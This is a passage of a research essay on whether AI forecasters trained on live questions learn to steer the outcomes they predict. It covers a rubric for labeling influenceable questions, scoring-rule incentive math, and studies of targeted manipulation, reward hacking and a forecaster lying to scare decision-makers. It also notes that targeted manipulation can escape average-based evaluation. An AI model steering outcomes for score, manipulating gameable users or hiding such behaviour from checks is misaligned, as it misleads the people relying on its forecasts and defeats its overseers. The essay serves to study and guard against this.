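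Chandak and colleagues also tested their model on Metaculus questions, after removing those about share prices and other Metaculus forecasts. Published forecasts can influence both kinds more directly than most questions, so applying the same filter to a training set would probably lower its share of exposed questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues discarded questions that a language model could not answer with high confidence. This probably removed some questions with weak resolution sources.

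### Why labels by topic mislead

Exposure varies widely within each topic. Politics includes both the winner of a national election and the words in an unscripted speech, and crypto includes both bitcoin and obscure tokens. Counting every question about politics, crypto or finance as exposed would ignore these differences and put the share in Afifi and colleagues' set at 74%.

The first column of figures in the table is from Afifi and colleagues. The percentages of exposed questions within each topic are invented.

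| Topic | Share of the set | Exposed within the topic | Exposed share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 40% | 50% | 20.0% |
| Crypto and finance | 34% | 60% | 20.4% |
| Weather, AI, technology and other | 26% | 30% | 7.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 48.2% |

On these assumptions, labeling by topic would wrongly count 33.6% of the set as exposed and miss exposed questions that make up another 7.8%. The total also depends heavily on details that topic labels leave out. If most of the crypto and finance questions were about bitcoin and other large markets, 10% might be a better guess than 60% for that row, and the total would fall to 31%.

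### A rubric for individual questions

The rubric below is an untested proposal. It uses the earlier formula for the influence slope α, but combines reach with uptake, because a forecast that people see and ignore has no effect.

To make the labels comparable, coders imagine that a well-known AI forecaster publishes a forecast for every question on the date when the model had to answer. The forecast stays online, where journalists can quote it. The coders then choose a rating in each row and multiply the three numbers. Adding them would give a question about an eclipse a high total even though no forecast can affect it, because the forecast has a huge audience and years of lead time.

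| | None (0) | Low (0.1) | High (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach and uptake | Nobody who can affect the answer would see and believe the forecast | A few would, or most have better information | Most would see it and take it seriously |
| Lead time | The answer is already fixed | People have time for only part of a response | People have time for a full response |
| Outcome elasticity | Nobody could or would act differently | People's reactions would matter only in a close case | People's reactions could easily change the answer |

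A question counts as exposed if the product of its ratings is at least 0.01. At that level, raising the forecast by ten percentage points would raise or lower the probability of the outcome by at least 0.1 percentage points. In practice, at least two ratings must be high and none can be zero. The highest possible value is 0.125, close to the earlier guess of 0.108 for the executive who reads the odds on her own product launch.

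Coders rate the resolution source separately. If readers could easily change the record before the question resolves, as they can with a small film's average user score, the question counts as exposed regardless of its other ratings. If only an insider could alter the record, coders can note the risk without changing the label, because a forecast alone seldom gives the insider a motive to alter it.

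Coders should judge a forecast's reach among the people with the most influence on the event. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that public odds affect donors, officials and journalists much more than ordinary voters. He expects the effect to be strongest when people find the odds credible, are trying to coordinate, and see a change that lasts. A change can fade quickly, as when Trump's odds on Polymarket rose 11 points after a debate in June 2024 but were only two points above their starting level four hours later. The argument is theoretical and does not measure changes in behaviour, but it is a good reason not to rate reach by audience size alone.

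### Six real questions

The table applies the rubric to six real questions, shortened slightly. The acquisition question is from Lightning Rod Labs' *Using the Future to Train Prediction Models*, which describes how the company generates questions. The ratings are judgments that another coder might dispute.

| Question | Source | Reach and uptake | Lead time | Elasticity | Product | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
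| Will Trump say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at today's press conference? | Turtel and colleagues | Low | High | High | 0.025 | Exposed |
| Which country will face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025? | Chandak and colleagues | Low | High | High | 0.025 | Exposed |
| Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026? | Mantic, Thinking Machines | Low | High | Low | 0.005 | Insulated |
| Will Trump have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026? | Afifi and colleagues | Low | Low | Low | 0.001 | Insulated |
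| Will any corporate acquisition exceed the $180.95 billion record by 1 June 2025? | Lightning Rod Labs | Low | Low | Low | 0.001 | Insulated |
| Will Real Madrid beat Paris Saint-Germain? | Thinking Machines | High | Low | None | 0 | Insulated |

None of these questions has a resolution source that ordinary readers could easily alter. The press conference question is rated high on lead time, despite its same-day deadline, because repeating a word takes seconds. The question about a meeting with Iran is rated low, even with 19 days left, because Trump had to attend in person and both governments had to agree.

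The tariff question is the hardest to label. A government that expects a tariff has a month to offer concessions, and the president can change his mind in a day. But a forecast may matter little in serious trade negotiations. A coder who rated elasticity low would get a product of 0.005 and label the question insulated.

The exposed share also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.01, the Venezuela question would count as exposed. Anyone who publishes an exposed share should therefore publish the threshold with it. These six questions are not a random sample, and several come from tests or explanations of a method, so two out of six is not an estimate of the share.

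### Two coders and a language model

Labelling 10,000 questions at three minutes each would take one person 500 hours. It would be faster to have a language model label the whole set and two people label a random sample of 300. Chen and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale. They identified markets about the user's own future by the question's opening words, such as "Will I", and two research assistants labelled a sample to check the results.

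The two coders should work separately and without knowing how the questions resolved. A resignation can look inevitable once it has happened, which might lead a coder to underestimate what a forecast could have changed.

Cohen's kappa measures how much more often the coders agree than they would by chance. Suppose they agree on 255 of the 300 questions, or 85%, and each labels about half of the questions as exposed. Two people who chose labels at random in those proportions would agree about 50% of the time. Kappa is therefore

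(0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Researchers often treat 0.70 as good enough, but the coders should still discuss the 45 disagreements and settle on a final label for each.

Percent agreement can be misleading when exposed questions are rare, because most of the agreement is about obviously insulated questions. Suppose two coders each label 5% of a weather-heavy set as exposed and agree on 92% of the questions. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.16.

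The language model then applies the same rubric, also without seeing the outcomes. If the developer needs to adjust the model's instructions, they should do so using different questions, so that the 300 remain a fair test. Language models can be reliable at labelling tasks much simpler than deciding whether a forecast could influence a minister. When Chandak and colleagues had models judge whether a forecaster's answer matched the true one, people agreed with at least 95% of the judgments they checked.

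High agreement between coders also doesn't prove that their labels are right. Two coders who both overestimate how closely ministers follow the odds will agree and still be wrong. An experiment could test the labels by publishing forecasts for a random half of the questions, but detecting a one-percentage-point difference in how often the answer is yes would take about 39,000 questions in each half, under the usual statistical standards.

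### Correcting for labelling errors

Once the language model has labelled the whole set, the developer can correct its total for the errors it made on the 300 questions. Sensitivity is the share of truly exposed questions that the model labels as exposed, and specificity is the share of truly insulated questions that it labels as insulated. Here, "truly" means according to the coders' final labels. The correction is

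share = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

As a hypothetical example, suppose the model labels 46% of the questions as exposed, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. The corrected share is (0.46 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.36/0.75 = 0.48. Applying these rates to 10,000 questions shows why the formula works. If 4,800 are exposed, the model correctly labels 4,080 of them. It also wrongly labels 520 of the 5,200 insulated questions as exposed, for a total of 4,600, or 46%.

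The two kinds of error nearly cancel out here, but they wouldn't in a set with few exposed questions. If only 5% of the questions were exposed, the same model would label almost 14% as exposed, and most of those labels would be wrong.

The coders' 300 labels would give a usable estimate even without the language model. If they labelled 48% as exposed, the 95% margin of error would be about six percentage points. Using the model's labels for all 10,000 questions, and the sample of 300 only to measure the model's errors, reduces the margin to about five points. This gain is modest, so the model's main benefit is that it labels every question. If the coders had checked only 50 questions, the margin would be about 12 points.

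The correction can also fail. If the model labelled 8% of a weather-heavy set as exposed, the formula would give an impossible share of about −3%. The true share could be close to zero, but the specificity measured on political questions may also be wrong for weather questions. A developer should therefore measure the model's errors separately for each training set. The margin also doesn't account for mistakes in the coders' final labels.

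### Counting questions, money or training weight

The exposed share can depend heavily on what the developer counts. In the table, whose numbers are all invented, 48 of 100 questions are exposed, but the insulated questions attract more betting and the exposed ones have more effect on the model.

| What the developer counts | Exposed | Insulated | Exposed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 48 | 52 | 48% |
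| Trading volume | $480,000 | $2,080,000 | 19% |
| Training weight | 72 | 52 | 58% |

Trading volume roughly indicates how many people are watching a question, but it can miss exposed questions that few people bet on. Chen and colleagues found that the median Manifold market about a user's own future attracted 383 units of play money from other users, compared with 1,542 for markets about outside events. If personal questions made up 10% of a set and typical volumes matched these medians, those questions would account for less than 3% of the trading. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides datasets on Polymarket's trades, disputes and settlements, which would let a developer weight questions by volume and find those with disputed answers.

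One event can produce many questions, which complicates the count. In the Thinking Machines guide, the match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid becomes three questions, one for each team and one for a draw. The guide's 613 training events produce 3,587 questions, of which it uses 1,024 by default. Some events have over 100 questions. If one of these were a speech with a question for each word, a single speaker could account for nearly 3% of the 3,587. Questions about the same speech are not independent evidence, so coders should sample events as well as questions.

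Synthetic questions can also largely determine the overall share of exposed questions when they far outnumber real ones. If 48% of the 10,000 Polymarket questions in Turtel and colleagues' 2025 paper were exposed, but only 20% of the 100,000 synthetic ones were, the share in the combined set would be about 23%.

A question's training weight is how much it changes the model, which depends partly on how often the developer uses it. Afifi and colleagues made one training pass through their set, while Chandak and colleagues made five. Repeating every question equally doesn't change the exposed share, but repeating only the political questions would.

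A question's weight also depends on how much the rewards differ between attempts at it. Suppose the reward is one minus the Brier score, and a model makes two attempts at each of two questions about events that both happen. On the first question it forecasts 20% and 80%, so its rewards are 0.36 and 0.96, each 0.30 from their average. On the second it forecasts 48% and 52%, so each reward is only about 0.02 from their average. The first question therefore gets about 15 times as much weight.

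Some training methods divide these differences by their standard deviation, which would give the two questions equal weight. Neither Mantic nor Chandak and colleagues did this. In Chandak and colleagues' training, a question's weight also depended on its form. Apart from penalties for bad formatting, an open-ended answer could earn between −1 and 2, and a yes-or-no answer between −1 and 0, so an open-ended question could have up to three times as much effect as a yes-or-no question.

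Whether exposed questions get more weight than insulated ones is unknown. They might if a model's attempts disagree more about a president's next decision than about tomorrow's temperature. A developer could find out by recording how far each attempt's reward is from the average for its question, then adding up these distances separately for exposed and insulated questions.

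## How the mix of training questions sets the incentive to steer outcomes

Exposed questions give a model an incentive to steer outcomes only if people can read its forecasts before the events. Training on events that are already over gives no direct reward for steering, even if every question is exposed. In live training, the mix of exposed and other questions affects the incentive, and the size of the effect depends on whether the model can tell the two kinds apart.

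### Accuracy and steering in one reward

Suppose a model's reward is one minus the Brier score, as in the training by Afifi and colleagues. If publishing a forecast of p gives the event a probability of f(p), the expected reward is

1 − f(p)(1 − p)² − (1 − f(p))p²

Training moves the forecast in whichever direction raises this reward. The gradient is the change in expected reward for each small increase in p:

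2(f − p) + f′(2p − 1)

Here f′ is the influence slope α at that forecast. The accuracy term, 2(f − p), moves the forecast towards the event's true chance. The steering term, f′(2p − 1), exists because the forecast also changes that chance and because predictable events earn better (lower) Brier scores. A forecaster who knows the true chance has an expected Brier score of 0.24 when that chance is 60% and 0.09 when it is 90%.

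If a forecast is above 50%, the forecaster can gain by raising it when it is self-fulfilling or lowering it when it is self-defeating, because either change makes the event more likely. At exactly 50%, the Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens, so the forecaster has no incentive to steer the outcome and the steering term is zero.

For every resolved question, f′ is 0, so the steering term disappears for any mix of resolved questions.

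Even live training doesn't always reward steering. A developer could treat each outcome as a fixed label and adjust the forecast towards it, as in ordinary supervised learning, which ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, methods like this end at or near a fixed point. Reinforcement learning can include the effect, because it also rewards the model for making the event easier to predict.

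### The forecast with the best expected score

Suppose an event's chance is f(p) = 0.7 + α(p − 0.7), where p is the published forecast. A forecast of 70% is a fixed point for any α and earns an expected reward of 0.79. Setting the gradient of the expected reward to zero gives the forecast that maximizes it, unless that forecast would exceed 100%.

| Influence slope α | Best-scoring forecast | Event's chance after publication | Gain over forecasting 70% |
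|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 68.3% | 70.2% | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.25% | 0.0005 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 74.5% | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 85% | 0.06 |

When α is 0.3, the best-scoring forecast is too high by 10.5 percentage points, even though an accurate forecast exists. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate (a fixed point of f) under any strictly proper scoring rule, given mild assumptions about f.

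They also limit how wrong the forecast can be. For a yes-or-no question and the Brier score, the gap between the forecast and the resulting chance is at most α times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the example, that limit is 0.3 × 35, or 10.5 points, which is exactly the gap. Since no forecast is more than 50 points from 50%, the gap cannot exceed half of α, which is five points for a slope of 0.1. The best-scoring forecast can be further from the fixed point than from the resulting chance, because the forecast also moves the chance away from the fixed point. In this example, the forecast is 15 points from the fixed point.

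For yes-or-no questions, a developer who knows a limit on the slope could make the gap as small as they like by using a different scoring rule. But that rule would have to penalize a small error at some probabilities far more than the same error at others, so a model might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. For questions with three or more possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues show that no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

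### How many forecasts it takes to learn to steer

The gains in the table are small compared with luck. An honest forecast of 70% earns 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't, so the standard deviation of a single reward is about 0.183. For the gain to equal two standard errors of the average, the number of independent forecasts must be about

(2 × 0.183/gain)²

This is about 540,000 forecasts when α is 0.1 and about 1,700 when α is 0.3. For the slope of 0.001 guessed earlier for a large election, it is about 84 trillion. Someone checking for steering would need more forecasts than this, because bolder forecasts have more variable rewards. In the example, the reward for a forecast of 85% has a standard deviation of 0.31, which raises the 1,700 to about 4,600.

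Training can start to shift forecasts with less evidence, since this only requires a detectable tendency for higher forecasts to score better than lower ones. Suppose α is 0.1 and a model publishes 65% on half of its questions and 75% on the other half. The higher forecasts score 0.004 more on average, which is eight times the gain from the best-scoring forecast, and that difference reaches two standard errors after about 34,000 questions.

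The training sets described earlier range from about 1,000 to about 110,000 questions. If a developer published forecasts on that many exposed questions and trained on the results, even the largest set would be too small to reveal the full gain at a slope of 0.1, though it could reveal the direction. A few thousand questions would be enough at a slope of 0.3, but slopes that high are probably rare, since even the earlier guess for the executive's product launch was only 0.108.

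The system that Han and colleagues built forecasts 500 questions each evening and looks up the answers the next evening. It discards the roughly 36% that have no answer by then, which leaves about 320 a day. At that rate, a developer who ran such a system on exposed questions, and published the forecasts as well as storing them, would have 1,700 scored forecasts in under a week but would need more than four and a half years to reach 540,000.

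### Dilution and targeting

Most training sets would mix exposed questions with insulated ones. If the model can't tell them apart, it can learn only a general habit, such as making every forecast slightly more extreme. This habit improves scores on exposed questions but reduces accuracy on insulated ones, so the incentive to learn it depends on the average across the set. A set in which 20% of the questions have a slope of 0.3 and the rest have a slope of zero creates the same incentive as one in which every question has a slope of 0.06.

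If the model can tell exposed questions from the others, it has the full incentive to steer outcomes on the exposed ones and can still forecast honestly on the rest. The share of exposed questions then affects only how quickly the model learns. The table assumes an honest forecast of 70% on every question and a slope of 0.3 on the exposed ones. The last two columns give the total number of questions, exposed and unexposed, needed for the gain to reach two standard errors.

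| Exposed share | Best forecast if the model can't tell | Best forecast on exposed questions if it can | Questions needed if it can't tell | Questions needed if it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| 50% | 74.3% | 85% | 81,000 | 3,400 |
| 20% | 71.4% | 85% | 5 million | 8,500 |
| 5% | 70.3% | 85% | 1.6 billion | 34,000 |

Adding insulated questions is therefore a strong protection only if the model can't distinguish them from the others, and a weak one otherwise. Finding only the direction of the reward also takes fewer questions in the diluted case. With a 20% share, comparing forecasts of 65% and 75% would take about 93,000 questions instead of five million.

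A language model can probably recognise many exposed questions, because the wording usually shows whether the answer depends on something like a minister's decision or on something like the weather. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) gives evidence that a model can learn in training to exploit such differences. In that study, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, users described a harmful urge, such as a wish to return to drugs. A few of these users, whom the researchers call gameable, approved of the chatbot if it encouraged the urge.

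When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It identified the gameable users from their descriptions, which in the main experiment implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

Approval is a much clearer signal than the outcome of an election, so a forecaster would learn more slowly. At a slope of 0.3, a model that could identify a 2% share of exposed questions would need about 85,000 questions for the gain to reach two standard errors. The experiment does show that a small share doesn't guarantee safety, but its users were language models following instructions, and nobody has repeated it with published forecasts.

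Williams and colleagues also found that targeting made the problem harder to notice. With 2% of users gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A developer who checked a forecaster's average accuracy could miss a similar problem. If the model overstated its forecasts by 10.5 points on 2% of questions, the average overstatement across all questions would be only 0.2 points. The developer should therefore compare forecasts with outcomes separately for exposed questions.

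Mixing in other training data didn't reliably help either. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on data with as much as 75% examples of safe behaviour, and the chatbots still learned much of the harmful behaviour. Insulated questions may fail for a similar reason, since honest forecasts about the weather don't discourage steering on a question about a speech.

### Several attempts scored against one outcome

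The calculations so far apply to training that compares forecasts published on different questions, each with its own outcome. Many forecasting projects instead make several attempts at each question and compare each attempt's score with the group's average. Han and colleagues use four attempts per question, and Afifi and colleagues use eight. This method removes nearly all of the reward for steering, because every attempt at a question is scored on the same outcome. If a published forecast makes the event more predictable, every attempt's score rises, and subtracting the average cancels the gain.

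Suppose three attempts each give a forecast of 70% and a fourth gives 74%, α is 0.3, and the developer publishes the average, 71%. The event's chance is then 70.3%.

| Comparison | Advantage of 74% over 70% |
|---|---|
| The forecast has no influence | −0.0016 |
| Both attempts face the outcome of publishing the average | −0.0014 |
| The developer publishes each forecast on a separate, similar question | +0.0042 |

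A 74% forecast would earn more than a 70% forecast if the developer published them on separate questions. Within a group of attempts at the same question, it earns less, as it should, because 70% is closer to the truth. Influence still helps the 74% attempt slightly, by 0.00024. In general, an attempt that differs from the others by δ gains 2αδ²/n from influence, where n is the number of attempts, so halving the difference cuts the gain to a quarter.

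An attempt of 66% would get the same help. When the attempts are spread evenly around their average, the steering effect therefore doesn't push the forecast up or down during training. The remaining accuracy term moves the average towards the chance of the event once that average is published, so training settles near a fixed point.

This is close to the methods that Oesterheld and colleagues recommend, which hold the event's chance fixed while improving the forecast, but the forecast can still influence the event. In the earlier bank example, the starting forecast would determine whether the model settled at a 10% or a 90% chance of a run. The model would earn no reward for choosing one over the other, but depositors would suffer far more runs at 90%.

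The protection also depends on what the developer subtracts from the reward. Turtel and colleagues got their best results in 2025 with ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's average. If that estimate depends only on the question, it can't cancel the benefit of an unusually predictable outcome. When the model makes four attempts per question and the developer publishes the average forecast, a quarter of the steering term remains. In the example with a slope of 0.3, the forecast would settle at about 72.4%, compared with 70% under group averages and 85% with one attempt per question.

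Dividing by the group's standard deviation, another common step, creates a different problem. Suppose two attempts are 68% and 72%, and the true chance is 70%. If the event happens, the higher attempt beats the average score by 0.012. If it doesn't, the higher attempt falls short by 0.028. Weighted by their chances, the gain and loss cancel (0.7 × 0.012 = 0.3 × 0.028), so neither attempt has an edge. After the division, however, both differences become 1, and the higher attempt has an expected advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Training then pushes the forecast upwards although it is already right.

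Turtel and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence in practice. When they trained a model with the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of the forecasts from the model trained with the division were exactly 0% or 100%. Both models trained on questions that had already resolved, so their forecasts could not affect the outcomes. But if a model with the same habit published a forecast of 100% in the example with a slope of 0.3, it would raise the event's chance from 70% to 79%, even though training had never rewarded it for steering.

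Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gets a similar cancellation by having several forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. If a forecaster makes the event easier to predict, its rivals become more accurate too, so it gains nothing.

Hudson applies this to forecasts of what would happen under each possible decision, like the pair in the earlier outbreak example: 60% if the authorities do nothing and 20% if they act. A lone forecaster has a reason to lie, because its expected Brier score is better if they act (0.16) than if they do nothing (0.24). It might publish 80% for doing nothing to frighten them into acting, and once they act, nobody can test the 80% forecast. A rival would have no reason to publish the same false forecast, and Hudson proves that with suitable rules for choosing between conflicting forecasts, the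 decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. The proof assumes that the forecasters all know the true probabilities, which rival AI systems would not.

A developer could also leave the outcome out of the reward. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) had another language model, which didn't know the outcome, grade how well their forecaster searched, weighed evidence and revised its probabilities. They did this because outcomes are a noisy measure of reasoning quality. In 150 attempts at live Polymarket questions, those with reasoning errors predicted the outcome correctly about as often as those without. Training on the grades improved the forecaster's Brier score on 229 ForecastBench questions from 0.192 to 0.151, compared with 0.184 for GPT-5.5.

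If a model is graded on its reasoning, a published forecast can't raise the grade by changing the event, so training no longer directly rewards steering. The model might instead learn to write reasoning that only looks careful to the grader. The grade is also used only in training, and developers still use outcomes to decide which finished model is best.

### Choosing between models by their live scores

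Even if no attempt earns a reward for steering, a developer can restore the incentive by keeping whichever model has the best live record. Suppose one version of a forecaster publishes 70% and another publishes 85% on similar exposed questions with a slope of 0.3. Each version's forecasts influence the outcomes it is scored on, so its record includes the benefit of making events more predictable. After 500 questions each, the version publishing 85% would have the better average about 71% of the time. A developer who keeps the version with the better average would therefore usually choose that one, even though 500 questions are far from statistically conclusive.

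*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this kind of selection. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and shows that changing the training method can reveal it. In one test, a program predicted two random quantities that each averaged zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the program less accurate at that step but removed the other's randomness at the next. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never learned to do this.

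The researchers then used population-based training, in which they trained many copies of the program together and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to accept errors now in exchange for easier predictions later, even though the reward had not changed. A forecasting model could similarly publish a poor forecast this month that makes next month's questions easier, and a developer who compared models over a year would favour that model.

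In a simulated news service, the same method also made predictions of users' clicks more accurate and changed the users' interests faster and further. Only programs with more than 60% accuracy caused the extra change, which suggests that weak forecasters may be safer in this respect than strong ones. Moving the programs between copies of their environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, nearly solved the problem in the simple tests but failed in the news service.

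Krueger and colleagues trained a program with Q-learning, an ordinary method that estimates the value of each action, and set it to maximize only its immediate reward. In three of five runs, the program still gave up immediate reward in a way that improved later rewards. Its past and present actions tended to match, so Q-learning failed to separate their effects.

Customers can apply the same selection without any developer intending it. If ten firms publish forecasts and clients leave the nine with the worst records, the remaining firm may be the one whose readers most often made its forecasts come true. This could happen even if all ten firms trained their models only on resolved questions.

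### Steering without a reward for it

A capable model might steer outcomes even if its training never rewarded steering. Training on resolved questions can't distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports whatever will earn the best score, because a proper scoring rule makes the two reports identical when the forecast has no influence. The reports differ only after the developer starts publishing them. In the example with a slope of 0.3, an honest model would publish 70% and a score-seeking one 85%. Hudson lists this as one way steering could arise without direct training for it. Another is for a model to consider several possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score.

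To steer an outcome, the model would also need to have learned that its forecast can affect the outcome and roughly how people would react. It may learn some of this from resolved questions, since the news it processes describes candidates, traders and officials responding to other people's forecasts.

There is some evidence that habits of this kind transfer from one task to another. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one group of scenarios consistently appeared in related scenarios, and often in quite different ones. But those models had already been rewarded for manipulating people, so the finding is a better guide to the effects of live training on a few exposed subjects than to the effects of training only on resolved questions. After such live training, a model rewarded for steering product launches might also try to steer elections, even though the direct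 reward for steering elections is too small to learn from.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts simple grid-based games, designed to expose unsafe behaviour, for language models. It concludes that reward hacking, or scoring well in ways the designers didn't intend, is a structural result of optimising an imperfect reward with a capable model, and that reinforcement learning doesn't correct it. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also treats reward hacking as a natural consequence of several interacting forces and describes mechanisms that escalate. Both works make it less plausible that steering would disappear by itself as models improve. They are weaker evidence that steering would appear at all, because a Brier score on a resolved question measures what the developer wants unusually well.

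Other results are more reassuring. In a 2024 study described by Williams and colleagues, Denison and colleagues found that models progressed from flattery to tampering with their own rewards only in very rare cases, even with a sequence of tasks designed to encourage it. In most of the tests by Krueger and colleagues, simple programs ignored opportunities to influence their future tasks unless the training method favoured programs that took them. But these programs had no general knowledge of the world, so they couldn't have worked out the opportunity in advance, as a large language model might.

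Once a model has learned to steer outcomes, it may not stop quickly when steering is no longer rewarded. In a toy experiment, Hudson found that competitive scoring removed learned manipulation faster and more completely than simply taking away the incentive for it. A developer who trained a forecaster on live questions and then returned to resolved ones might therefore still have a forecaster that steers.

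A developer can test for score-seeking without publishing any forecasts. It could tell a model trained on resolved questions that an event has a 70% chance if the model publishes 70%, and that the chance rises by 0.3 points for each point the model adds to its forecast. An answer of 85% would show that the model had put its score ahead of accuracy. An answer of 70% would be weaker evidence that it doesn't do so, since a model may treat an explicit puzzle differently from a real forecasting question. The developer should ask the same questions before and after training, describing the influence through news articles in some versions and in plain numbers in others.
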